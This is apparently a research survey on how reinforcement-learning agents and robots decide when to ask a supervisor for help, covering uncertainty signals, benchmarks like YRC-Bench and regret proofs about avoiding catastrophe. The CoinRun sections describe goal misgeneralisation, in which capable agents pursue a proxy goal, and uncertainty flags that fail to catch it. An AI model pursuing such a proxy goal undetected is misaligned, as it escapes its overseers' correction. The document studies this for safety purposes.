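This signal mixes several kinds of uncertainty. In one set of grids, the agent moves as intended only 45% of the time and otherwise moves in a random direction, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. In another grid, it sees only the 5 by 5 area around it and cannot always distinguish two places that look alike. A supervisor who sees the whole map can resolve that ambiguity, but more training would not. In a state the agent has rarely visited, the estimates of Q and M may also be wrong, so the variance there partly reflects a lack of data. Mohammedalamen and colleagues criticize methods that use the distribution of returns for mixing kinds of uncertainty in the same way. Asking for help because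 of random movement was still useful on the slippery grids, but only because the supervisor's moves never slipped.

Singi and colleagues compared HULA with agents that learned to ask during training, with a penalty for each request. On a grid with traps, the two methods earned similar returns for the same number of requests. On the grid with limited vision, HULA did better when it could make between about three and eight requests. It made no requests in training, while each of the other agents made about 70,000 on the fully visible grids.

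The penalty-based agents did better than HULA on a grid with a shortcut through a risky alley. They had learned that help would be available, so they headed for the alley and asked for help there. HULA had learned its route as if it would never have help, so it usually went around the alley. An agent that learns from the results of its requests can plan a route that it could not follow safely without help.

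Variance can also be low where help is most valuable. A robot that will certainly stay stuck without help gets the same poor return every time, so the variance of its return is zero. HULA would not ask for help there, even if a supervisor could free the robot with a single instruction.

### Asking where help is likely to work

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict the benefit of help directly. The robot explores unknown ground, and a supervisor can redirect it by placing a waypoint on its map. At each step, a network estimates the value of asking for help and the value of continuing alone. During training, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after an intervention.

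The training data came from 134 simulated missions. A request that leads the robot to new ground earns between 6 and 11 points, and one that the supervisor answers but that produces no progress loses 1. If nobody responds, the robot loses 1 point if it gets moving by itself and earns 1 if it stays stuck. Useful requests lose no points for taking the supervisor's time, so that time counts only indirectly.

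Jiang and colleagues first tested the policy in simulation, using models of experienced and novice supervisors who always responded immediately. They compared it with a fixed rule under which the robot asks for help when it has barely moved for 12 seconds or has found no new ground for 10. Another version applied simple cut-offs to the two predictions, so the robot asked for help when it was likely to make little progress alone and more with help.

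| Supervisor | Method | Area explored | Recovery time | Area per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Fixed rule | 199 m² | 71 s | 8 m² |
| Experienced | Predictions with cut-offs | 219 m² | 44 s | 15 m² |
| Experienced | Learned policy | 232 m² | 29 s | 21 m² |
| Novice | Fixed rule | 190 m² | 101 s | 5 m² |
| Novice | Predictions with cut-offs | 205 m² | 64 s | 11 m² |
| Novice | Learned policy | 217 m² | 41 s | 17 m² |

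Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 states with and without an intervention, because a robot that makes progress after requesting help might have recovered anyway. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, which is good evidence that the interventions were useful.

They then asked 20 people to supervise a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking the objects it detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. The robot explored an average of 569 m² when it never asked for help, 596 m² with the fixed rule and 678 m² with the learned policy. It made 17.0 requests per session with the fixed rule and 10.7 with the learned policy, while the share of requests that led to an intervention and then to progress rose from 47% to 63%. People reported the lowest workload with the learned policy, but their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

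These results support learning from the effects of past help, though most participants were novices and the study covered only one task. None of the comparison methods asked for help based on epistemic uncertainty alone, so the study does not show how much better the learned policy is than an ordinary flag for unfamiliar states.

### Handing over to an imperfect supervisor

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) measured how much a simulated robot arm gains from a supervisor that also makes mistakes. The arm's policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before each attempt, the robot can refer the task to the supervisor, a second policy with broader training.

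The signal measures how far the current observation is from the robot's training demonstrations, using the policy's internal representation. With only one demonstration at distance d, and leaving out a small correction, the score is

u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly familiarity fades with distance. The score is 0 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The full formula combines all the demonstrations. It requires no second policy, unlike an ensemble.

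Keller and colleagues tested the signal by referring the most unfamiliar starting situations first and measuring the gain in success. A score of 0 means no better than referring at random, and 1 means as good as choosing with hindsight. Across ten tasks, two versions of the signal scored 0.50 and 0.51, slightly above the 0.48 for the disagreement between two policies. But ranking tasks by number of demonstrations, fewest first, scored 0.52. When the policy had some demonstrations of every task and the signal was used to choose among starting situations within a task, the better version scored only 0.11. The signal mainly identified tasks with little training data, and the starting situations within a task differed too little to test it further.

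Keller and colleagues therefore changed the images and instructions and trained a new supervisor on the same kinds of changes. The table shows each policy's success rate.

| Starting situation | Robot's policy | Supervisor | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79% | 79% | 0 points |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Instruction heavily reworded | 13% | 58% | 45 points |
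| Object names replaced by synonyms | 27% | 68% | 41 points |
| Average of all alterations | 58% | 71% | 13 points |

With these alterations, the better version of the signal scored 0.46 within tasks, compared with 0.40 for disagreement between two policies. But unfamiliarity only partly predicted how useful help would be. Image noise did little harm, so the robot did not need to ask for help. Moving the camera hurt both policies about equally, so asking gained little. When something partly hid the target object, the supervisor did 9 points worse than the robot, so asking would have lowered the chance of success.

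The signal's usefulness here also depended on the supervisor's training. The largest gains came from alterations the supervisor had learned to handle, and Keller and colleagues did not test it on unfamiliar kinds of failure. They also did not include a human supervisor, a handover during an attempt or a penalty for each request.

### When the price changes or the answer is unclear

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) penalized use of the supervisor's time and allowed for unhelpful answers. After a simulated robot fails, it can make a repair based on its own diagnosis or first ask what went wrong. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong diagnosis adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The supervisor gives the right cause 80% of the time, a useless answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time.

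If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected cost is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking. The robot should therefore ask when p is below about 0.59. At p = 0.4, for example, the expected cost is 5.4 for asking and 7 for acting. If the price of a question rises to 6, the robot should ask only when p is below 0.24, and at a price of 10 it should never ask.

Six small open models did not follow this rule when Pathak and Krishna stated the costs in the prompt. Three asked every time, even at a cost of 10, and one asked in fewer than a third of cases even when the cost was low. The models' stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna recommend using the robot's measured accuracy and the stated costs to decide whether to ask instead.

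When the robot dropped an object, its force sensors recorded the cause almost perfectly, but its camera mostly missed it. Four of the six models diagnosed these grasp failures better when given the force readings as text, so a robot may be able to check a sensor before asking a person for help.

The wording of the supervisor's answer also mattered. When the supervisor named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options, one model chose the right repair 79% of the time. That fell to 54% when the supervisor used everyday language, such as saying that the object kept sliding out of the fingers. Another model fell from 77% to 48%, while two others did about equally well with either wording.

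## CoinRun and YRC-Bench: flags that fire too late

Pathak and Krishna's robot considers asking for help only after it has failed. Ideally, a flag fires while a supervisor can still prevent the mistake. Kenton and colleagues could predict falls in the platform game CoinRun only at the last moment. Researchers have also used CoinRun to test flags on another kind of mistake, in which an agent runs and jumps well but heads for the wrong place.

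### A coin in the wrong place

The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward, worth 10. In the usual training levels, the coin is always beside the wall at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

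This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. While the coin is at the far right, running right and going for the coin earn the same reward, so training does not favour the intended goal. Getting stuck or running into a monster is instead a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can do more harm pursuing the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation is also hard to flag, because an agent that runs past the coin may be as sure of its next move as it was in training.

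A designer who foresees the problem can often fix it by varying the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it far less often. Other tasks need more variation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

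Their alternative was to train more on levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. A mouse that ignores misplaced cheese has high regret in those mazes, so it trains on them more. With this method, 1% was enough. But if no training level separates the two goals, the method usually has nothing to select. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this case may need other assumptions, such as a supervisor the agent can ask.

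### Requests at the far wall

Trinh and colleagues tested that option with two agents. They trained the first on the usual levels and the second, which served as the supervisor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with misplaced coins. Whenever its signal crossed the threshold, the supervisor chose the action for that one time step. A run earned 10 if it ended at the coin and 0 otherwise.

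All five signals based on the agent's action probabilities gave better results than no help, even when the agent rarely asked for help. None was significantly better than the others. But the agent made most of its requests at the far-right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when the coin came into view.

The wall is a reasonable place for a flag to fire, because in training the level ended when the agent reached the coin there, so the agent had almost no experience of standing at the wall with the level still running. But by then the agent has already made the mistake of passing the coin. Late requests for help probably still helped because passing the coin is not fatal, and a supervisor can turn the agent round.

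The ask rates also suggest that the signals barely responded to the change. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, a threshold set to flag 20% of steps on the training levels also flagged close to 20% on the new levels, and the rates were similarly close at other thresholds. If the misplaced coins had made the agent much less certain overall, the ask rate would have risen.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the detector of unusual observations. Results were clearly better than with the action probabilities when it used the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when it used raw images. The coin takes up very few pixels, far fewer than the background, the ground or the monsters.

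An agent that asked at random did significantly better than the agents that used action probabilities, and about as well as those that used the detectors. The detector on internal features did prompt requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin. It may therefore have worked for much the same reason as random asking.

### Why random asking did well

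Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many of them came early. Suppose a run takes 100 steps, the agent passes the coin at step 50, and it asks for help on 10 steps. If it asks only at the wall, all ten requests come too late. If it asks at random, about five come before the coin, and the chance of at least one in the ten steps just before the coin is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

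CoinRun suits this strategy because a few well-timed moves by the supervisor may be enough to reach the coin. Random asking would give little protection if a single wrong step were fatal, because an agent that asks 10% of the time has only a 10% chance of asking on that step. Members of the same group have studied such irreversible mistakes mathematically.

The simulated supervisor also makes asking for help at random look more practical than it is. It can take over for a single step, hand back control and take over again moments later, which a person could hardly do in a fast game. Trinh and colleagues suggest that future agents should ask for longer periods of help, partly to reduce the overhead of switching.

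In other settings, choosing questions by uncertainty sometimes beats choosing them at random. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) compares the two strategies when a system must identify what kind of new task it faces. Uncertainty-based questions reduced the error faster when the new task differed greatly from the training tasks, but the two strategies did about equally well when the new task was similar to them.

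The result was less favourable in *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025), which simulates an agent whose information goes out of date halfway through. Choosing questions by uncertainty gave lower errors than random choice before the change but higher errors immediately after it, because the agent was still confident in its old beliefs. The CoinRun agent has a similar problem. It is confident about running right, so its uncertainty gives it little reason to ask until it reaches the wall.

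### Help policies trained on the test levels

Trinh and colleagues trained two help policies directly on levels with misplaced coins to find out how much better the requests for help could be. At each step, a help policy chose whether the agent or the supervisor would act. A designer could not normally train a help policy this way, because the new conditions are unknown in advance. Both policies did far better than all the other methods, and also did better than the supervisor playing alone.

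One policy used the game image, while the other used only the agent's internal features. The table shows how often each asked for help.

| Input to the help policy | Coin in view | No coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The policy with the image asked for help when the coin appeared. The other policy tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy for a policy that could not tell where the coin was.

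Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. The agent can collect every coin in training by running right, so representing the coin would not increase its reward. If the coin is missing from the features, its appearance cannot trigger a flag computed from them.

Some results from Langosco and colleagues support this inference. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates its expected return, gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

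However, Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat. Trinh and colleagues tested different agents, but the result makes it doubtful that agents of this kind ignore the coin completely. The features may contain a weak trace of the coin that the help policy did not learn to use. Training a small network to tell from the features alone whether a coin is in view would test this more directly.

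### YRC-Bench

CoinRun is one game with one kind of change, so Danesh and colleagues built a benchmark to compare ways of asking for help across many tasks. In their 2025 preprint, they compared 23 methods in 19 environments and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. They later published the benchmark in a journal as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), where YRC stands for "yield and request control".

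| Suite | Environments | Tasks | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 3 | Gridworlds with obstacles such as locked doors and lava | Larger grids |
| Procgen | 11 | Video games, including CoinRun | Harder levels |
| CLIPort | 5 | A simulated robot arm that follows instructions | New shapes and colours of objects |

YRC-Bench makes CoinRun's levels harder rather than moving the coin, so it mainly tests whether an agent asks for help when it lacks skill. A lack of skill should be easier to detect than a wrong goal.

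The simplest methods always ask, never ask, or toss a coin at every step. Another asks at random with a probability the designer tunes. The rest include five signals based on the agent's outputs and several versions of Deep SVDD, which use the observation, the agent's internal features, its action probabilities or a combination of them.

Each step of help reduces the return by a fraction α of the supervisor's average reward per step. The score is the area under the curve of return against α. Danesh and colleagues test each policy with six values of α, the highest being 1, and run 1,600 episodes at each value. In the invented example below, every run takes 100 steps and the supervisor earns 10 per run when it acts alone, so each step of help reduces the return by 0.1α.

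| Policy | Return before the penalty | Ask rate | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Area from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 4 | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always ask | 10 | 100% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask at random | 7 | 30% | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Ask when a good flag fires | 9 | 30% | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

Always asking is best when asking carries no penalty and worst when α is 1. The good flag has the highest overall score because each of its requests helps more than a random one, and it still leaves most of the work to the agent.

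### Choosing a threshold by rehearsal

Trinh and colleagues could compare signals across all thresholds, but a designer who releases an agent has to pick one. The best threshold depends on conditions that the agent has not met yet. Danesh and colleagues try to solve this by rehearsing the handover on the training tasks:

1. The designer trains a weaker version of the agent, for example by giving it only 10 demonstrations instead of 100.
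2. The fully trained agent plays the supervisor, since it is already good at the training tasks.
3. The weaker agent performs the training tasks 64 times while the designer records its signal. Every tenth percentile of the recorded values becomes a candidate threshold.
4. The designer tries each candidate in the rehearsal and keeps the one with the best result.
5. The real agent then uses that threshold with the real supervisor on the new tasks.

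The weaker agent is meant to struggle with the training tasks much as the real agent will struggle with new ones, but the two may struggle in different ways. An undertrained agent may be unsure of many actions, while a fully trained agent may make confident mistakes in new conditions. A threshold that suits the weaker agent could then be too strict or too lenient for the real one.

The rehearsal also requires a rough estimate of how well the agent will do on the new tasks without help. Danesh and colleagues use this estimate to check that the weaker agent is weak enough. Its reward must be at most half the full agent's reward in training, and at most five times the full agent's reward on the new tasks. They dropped several environments that failed these conditions, and say the rehearsal worked poorly in many of them. Their results therefore come from environments where a reasonable rehearsal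 was possible.

In those environments, the rehearsal usually worked well. When Danesh and colleagues instead chose settings by their true performance on the new tasks, the results changed little in most environments. The two notable exceptions were CoinRun and a combat game called Bossfight.

A threshold set on familiar data can also work without a rehearsal if the signal rises when tasks get harder. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that escalates uncertain maths problems to reasoning that uses more compute. Its designers set the threshold on 300 problems from a standard test, then mixed 20, 40 or 60 harder competition problems into sets of 200. The error rate stayed below its target in every case because the system escalated the harder problems more often. In CoinRun, however, the ask rate hardly changed when the coin moved. A designer cannot predict from familiar data alone whether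 the signal will rise on unfamiliar tasks.

### Which methods worked

No method in Danesh and colleagues' comparison scored highest in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Methods tuned by the rehearsal came first in 14, and a fixed rule did best in the other five. Tuned random asking also beat more elaborate methods in several environments, so the CoinRun result was not isolated.

As an upper reference point, Danesh and colleagues trained oracle policies on the new tasks with the real supervisor, much like the help policies in CoinRun. Ordinary methods came close to the oracles in three environments: a grid with a locked door, a grid with a gap in a strip of lava, and a climbing game. They suggest that the lava grid is easier for a flag because it clearly separates confident moves from uncertain ones at the lava's edge.

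On the robot-arm tasks, no ordinary method matched even the weakest oracle. When the arm had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the best ordinary method scored 0.73 and the weakest oracle 0.83. The relative gaps on the other four tasks ranged from about 21% to 40%.

### How much the failures prove

At least some of these failures come from the way the methods use an agent's uncertainty, so the results don't show that uncertainty is useless for deciding when to ask.

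Nearly all the ordinary methods that use a signal compare one number with one threshold. The weakest oracle on the box-packing task used only the agent's action probabilities, which the ordinary methods also had, yet it outperformed them. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that a threshold did not extract.

For example, an agent might be evenly split between jumping and walking at a dangerous ledge, and also between two equally good routes on flat ground. Its highest action probability is 50% in both cases, so a threshold on that number must flag both or neither. A trained policy can use information about which actions are competing to flag only the ledge.

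When Danesh and colleagues replaced the simple rules with oracle policies, performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In CoinRun, the help policy that asked for help near ledges also did much better than one of the Deep SVDD detectors that used the same kind of internal features, even though the policy seemed unable to locate the coin.

These comparisons are not entirely fair, because the oracles practised on the new tasks. They are good evidence that better rules exist, but not that a designer could find those rules before release. An agent that keeps learning after release could also practise on new tasks, but it would make some of its mistakes while learning.

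The agent's own training is another likely cause. In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles did better when their input included the raw observation than when they relied on the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent trained only to do its task does not develop easily extracted information about its uncertainty. The difference was smaller in the gridworlds, where observations are simple and the agent's features already capture most of the relevant information.

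However, the Deep SVDD detector that used raw CoinRun images barely did better than the action probabilities, so access to the image is not enough by itself. The detector had no way to determine that a coin in the wrong place matters more than an unusual background, whereas the oracle could learn this from the rewards on the new levels.

The supervisors were also simulated. In the games and gridworlds, they were agents trained on the new tasks, and the robot arm's supervisor was a program with hand-written rules. Neither kind has the delays or lapses in concentration that a person would have. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that human supervisors vary more and have biases, and that the burden of helping may change over time. Frequent single-step requests would probably be less useful with human supervisors, which would hurt random asking in particular. A person who took over for longer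 might also correct the agent's course more effectively than one who made a single move.

### Later work on timing

Designers could also try to predict, before release, what goal an agent has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to test whether their training predicts their behaviour. If designers could predict that an agent would run to the right, they could add levels with misplaced coins to its training or write a specific rule for when it should ask for help.

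Efficiency is still a problem for agents that do ask. *Problem setting*, in the documentation for duo-ai, a software library for such agents, calls extremely efficient requests an open challenge.

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses when a robot should ask a supervisor to take over. The robot then learns from what the supervisor does. If the robot asks too early, the supervisor spends time demonstrating what it can already do, and if it asks too late, the demonstration may miss the part it needs to learn.

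Their signal comes from inside the robot's policy, at the point where a vision-language model passes its features to the part that chooses movements. The method finds the main directions in which these features vary during successful demonstrations, then measures how far new features lie outside those directions. Suppose there are only two features, and the familiar points all lie on a horizontal line. A new point 3 units to the right of their average and 4 units above it gets a score of 4, because the score counts only the distance from the line.

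Zhao and colleagues take the highest score from each successful run and set the first threshold at a high percentile of those scores. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of successful runs would raise a false alarm. A threshold set instead at the 95th percentile of individual step scores would flag 5% of all steps, so most long runs could contain at least one false alarm.

The method then adjusts the threshold with experience. If the supervisor begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the method lowers the threshold. If there was nothing to undo and the robot would have chosen nearly the same actions as the supervisor, the request probably came too early, so the method raises it. The method multiplies the threshold by exp(−β) to lower it and by exp(β) to raise it, so with β = 0.1 each adjustment is about 10%.

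Alarms based on these internal features fell within the preferred time window more often than alarms based on the robot's input or actions. Zhao and colleagues note that unusual inputs can appear before the robot needs help, while inconsistent actions may appear only after it has gone wrong. They tested 11 manipulation tasks, and in most settings the robots succeeded more often after learning from these requests than from those triggered by other methods.

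Internal features worked better here than in CoinRun, possibly because vision-language models learn from a wide range of images and text, so their features may represent objects that have never affected the robot's reward. The CoinRun agent learned its features only by playing for coins.

The adjustments could still miss the kind of failure seen in CoinRun, because the threshold changes only after the supervisor has taken over. If the threshold starts too high, a robot could repeatedly pursue the wrong goal without asking for help, and nothing would lower it.

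## Proofs that asking for help can prevent catastrophe

In CoinRun, a supervisor could turn the agent around after it had run past the coin. Other mistakes are permanent, and an agent that might make one cannot safely learn by trying every action. Researchers have proved several results about when such an agent can stay safe by asking for help and how often it has to ask.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

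Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the run lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that picks one action will earn about 1,000 in one version of the problem and nothing in the version with the actions swapped. An agent that tosses a coin will average about 500 in both, and no rule can guarantee a higher average. A flag for unfamiliar actions would correctly fire, but without outside knowledge the agent could still only guess.

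Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because the environment resets after each episode. Another approach judges the agent only by how well it does from its current state onwards. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell succeeds by this standard, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

A supervisor who knows where the actions lead can solve the problem with one answer. It is harder to show that an agent can manage with few answers when it keeps meeting new states.

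### Why small risks add up

The earlier paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) models an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. At each step, the agent sees a state and either chooses an action or asks the supervisor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the probability of finishing the run without a catastrophe.

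An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on every step has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each time. Over 1,000 steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. It needs a payoff of about 0.99999 per step to raise that chance to 99%.

Standard theory measures an algorithm by its regret, which here is the gap between the supervisor's performance and the agent's. It usually requires only that the average regret per step approach zero as runs get longer, which is too weak when one mistake can cause a catastrophe. Suppose the agent's risk of catastrophe is 1% per step in a run of 100 steps and 0.1% per step in a run of 10,000. The risk per step is ten times lower in the second run, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 37% to about 0.005%.

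Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero. They define it as

regret = ln(supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − ln(agent's chance)

If the supervisor would have a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 97% chance, the regret is about 0.01. The rate at which the agent asks for help must also approach zero, since an agent that always asks would have no regret.

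The agent never sees the payoffs. In practice, people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the supervisor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to states it hasn't asked about.

For this, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that the supervisor's action in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. For example, a doctor who safely ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably do the same with one of 3.1 mm that is otherwise similar. Formally, if the agent is in state s and copies the supervisor's action from state s′, the payoff differs from that of the supervisor's own action in s by at most

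L × (distance between s and s′)

The constant L limits how quickly the danger can grow with distance. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, copying the answer for the 3 mm spot adds at most 0.001 to the risk for the 3.1 mm spot.

### When the supervisor's choices have no pattern

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose ask rate approaches zero, there are problems on which its regret grows without limit, even if the supervisor never causes a catastrophe. In the worst case, the agent's own chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero as runs get longer.

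The proof divides a line of possible states into many short sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, and a separate coin toss decides which is which, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle, where it is as large as local generalisation allows.

Suppose the agent asks 10,000 times in a million steps, there are 100,000 sections, and L is 1. The agent gets no answer in at least 90% of the sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about half the time. It takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 400,000, which leaves only about a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it asks 100,000 times in 100 million steps and the problem's designer chooses the number of sections to match, its chance of avoiding catastrophe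 is about 2%.

These problems are hard because the supervisor's policy is arbitrary in every section, and longer runs have more sections. Plaut and colleagues therefore add the condition that the supervisor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if catastrophes were impossible. This condition has two versions.

In one version, the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, the class of all policies that ignore spots below some size and treat the rest has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy treats a small spot and ignores a larger one. This version also requires that new states not concentrate too heavily in any small region.

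The other version allows an adversary to choose the states, but it has a stricter condition: the policy class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. If a class has Littlestone dimension d, a suitable learner makes at most d mistakes when it sees the right action after every step. The X-ray policies have an infinite Littlestone dimension if the cut-off can be any size, because an adversary can keep choosing spots closer and closer in size to the cut-off.

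Under either version, both the regret and the ask rate can approach zero.

### Asking when the nearest answer is too far away

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar states. At each step, it does the following:

1. The default learner proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and draws one at random, favouring those with higher weights.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for the nearest state in which the supervisor chose the proposed action.
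3. If that state is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks for help. It takes the supervisor's action and stores the state and the answer.
4. If the state is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks for help at random times, even in familiar states. The default learner uses these answers to reduce the weight of policies that would have chosen differently from the supervisor.

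Suppose the threshold is 0.2 mm, and the supervisor has said to ignore a 3 mm spot and treat a 5 mm one. The default learner proposes ignoring a new 3.1 mm spot. The nearest "ignore" answer is 0.1 mm away, so the agent goes ahead. If the learner had proposed treatment, the nearest "treat" answer would have been 1.9 mm away, and the agent would have asked for help. For a 4 mm spot, the agent asks whatever the learner proposes.

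The default learner limits how often the agent departs from the supervisor's choice, and the distance test limits how much risk each departure adds. If the agent makes 500 such mistakes, each adding at most 0.00002 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 1%. The agent may therefore make many mistakes, as long as each is close to something the supervisor approved.

A smaller threshold makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more answers. Halving the threshold means the agent needs about twice as many answers to cover a line and eight times as many to cover a three-dimensional space.

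Plaut and colleagues prove that, for an agent running for T steps in n dimensions, regret is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, and the number of requests for help is at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In one dimension, ignoring constants and the logarithm, lengthening the run from a million steps to a trillion lowers the bound on regret from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help from 10% to 1%.

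These figures compare separate runs of different lengths. Within a run, the accumulated risk does not shrink. The designer has to choose a smaller threshold for a longer run, which requires knowing the length in advance or re-estimating it as the run goes on.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent may avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues covers agents that must also earn reward in environments where some moves are irreversible. It compares the total reward of an agent and a supervisor who start in the same state and then act separately. If the supervisor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

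The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The proof starts with a learner that sees the supervisor's action after every step, then modifies it to ask at random steps and learn only from the answers. If the original learner makes at most 10 mistakes and the modified one asks on 1% of steps, the modified one makes at most 1,000 mistakes in expectation, because it finds out about only one mistake in a hundred on average.

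**From occasional feedback to avoiding catastrophe.** This reduction adds the distance test. Any learner that makes few enough mistakes can serve as the default, whereas the earlier paper proved its result for one particular learner.

**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** This reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret, which they now measure by adding up the differences in payoff.

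The factor of T + 1 appears because a single wrong move may take the agent somewhere the supervisor would never have gone, where it can lose up to 1 point on every remaining step. If the total probability of such a move is 0.001 in a run of 10,000 steps, the expected loss is at most about 10 points.

To make this argument precise, the proof splits the loss into the part due to being in worse states and the part due to choosing worse actions in those states. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. The same guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including those that represent the probability of moving to particular states.

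By the main theorem, the regret and the number of requests both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. In one dimension this is T^(3/4). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that allows 1,000 requests in 10,000 steps and a million in 100 million steps, so the maximum ask rate falls from 10% to 1%. The bound on average regret per step falls equally fast.

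In the journal version, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) say they may be the first to prove that an agent can earn high reward while needing less and less help, even when it starts without knowing its environment, may meet an unlimited range of states and cannot start again after a mistake. Two earlier methods with similar guarantees assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. A 2012 result for environments with infinitely many states, in which the agent could recover from every mistake, had the same exponent in its growth rate, so irreversible moves do not worsen that rate when a supervisor is available.

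The agent does not see rewards either and learns only what the supervisor would do. It can approach the supervisor's performance but cannot discover a better policy.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can do better than its supervisor and does not need a measure of distance. The agent starts with a large set of world models, possible descriptions of how its environment works, and gives each a probability that it updates as it gains experience.

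At each step, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until together they hold more than a set share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then finds the policy whose lowest return across these models is highest. This resembles the k-of-N procedure that made agents cautious about pictures of clothing, but the models here also include uncertainty about where actions lead.

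To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the supervisor from its beliefs. It calculates how well the supervisor would do in that world. The agent asks if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its best worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the supervisor, and that the agent's probability of asking for help approaches zero. In one example, the supervisor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5. The agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

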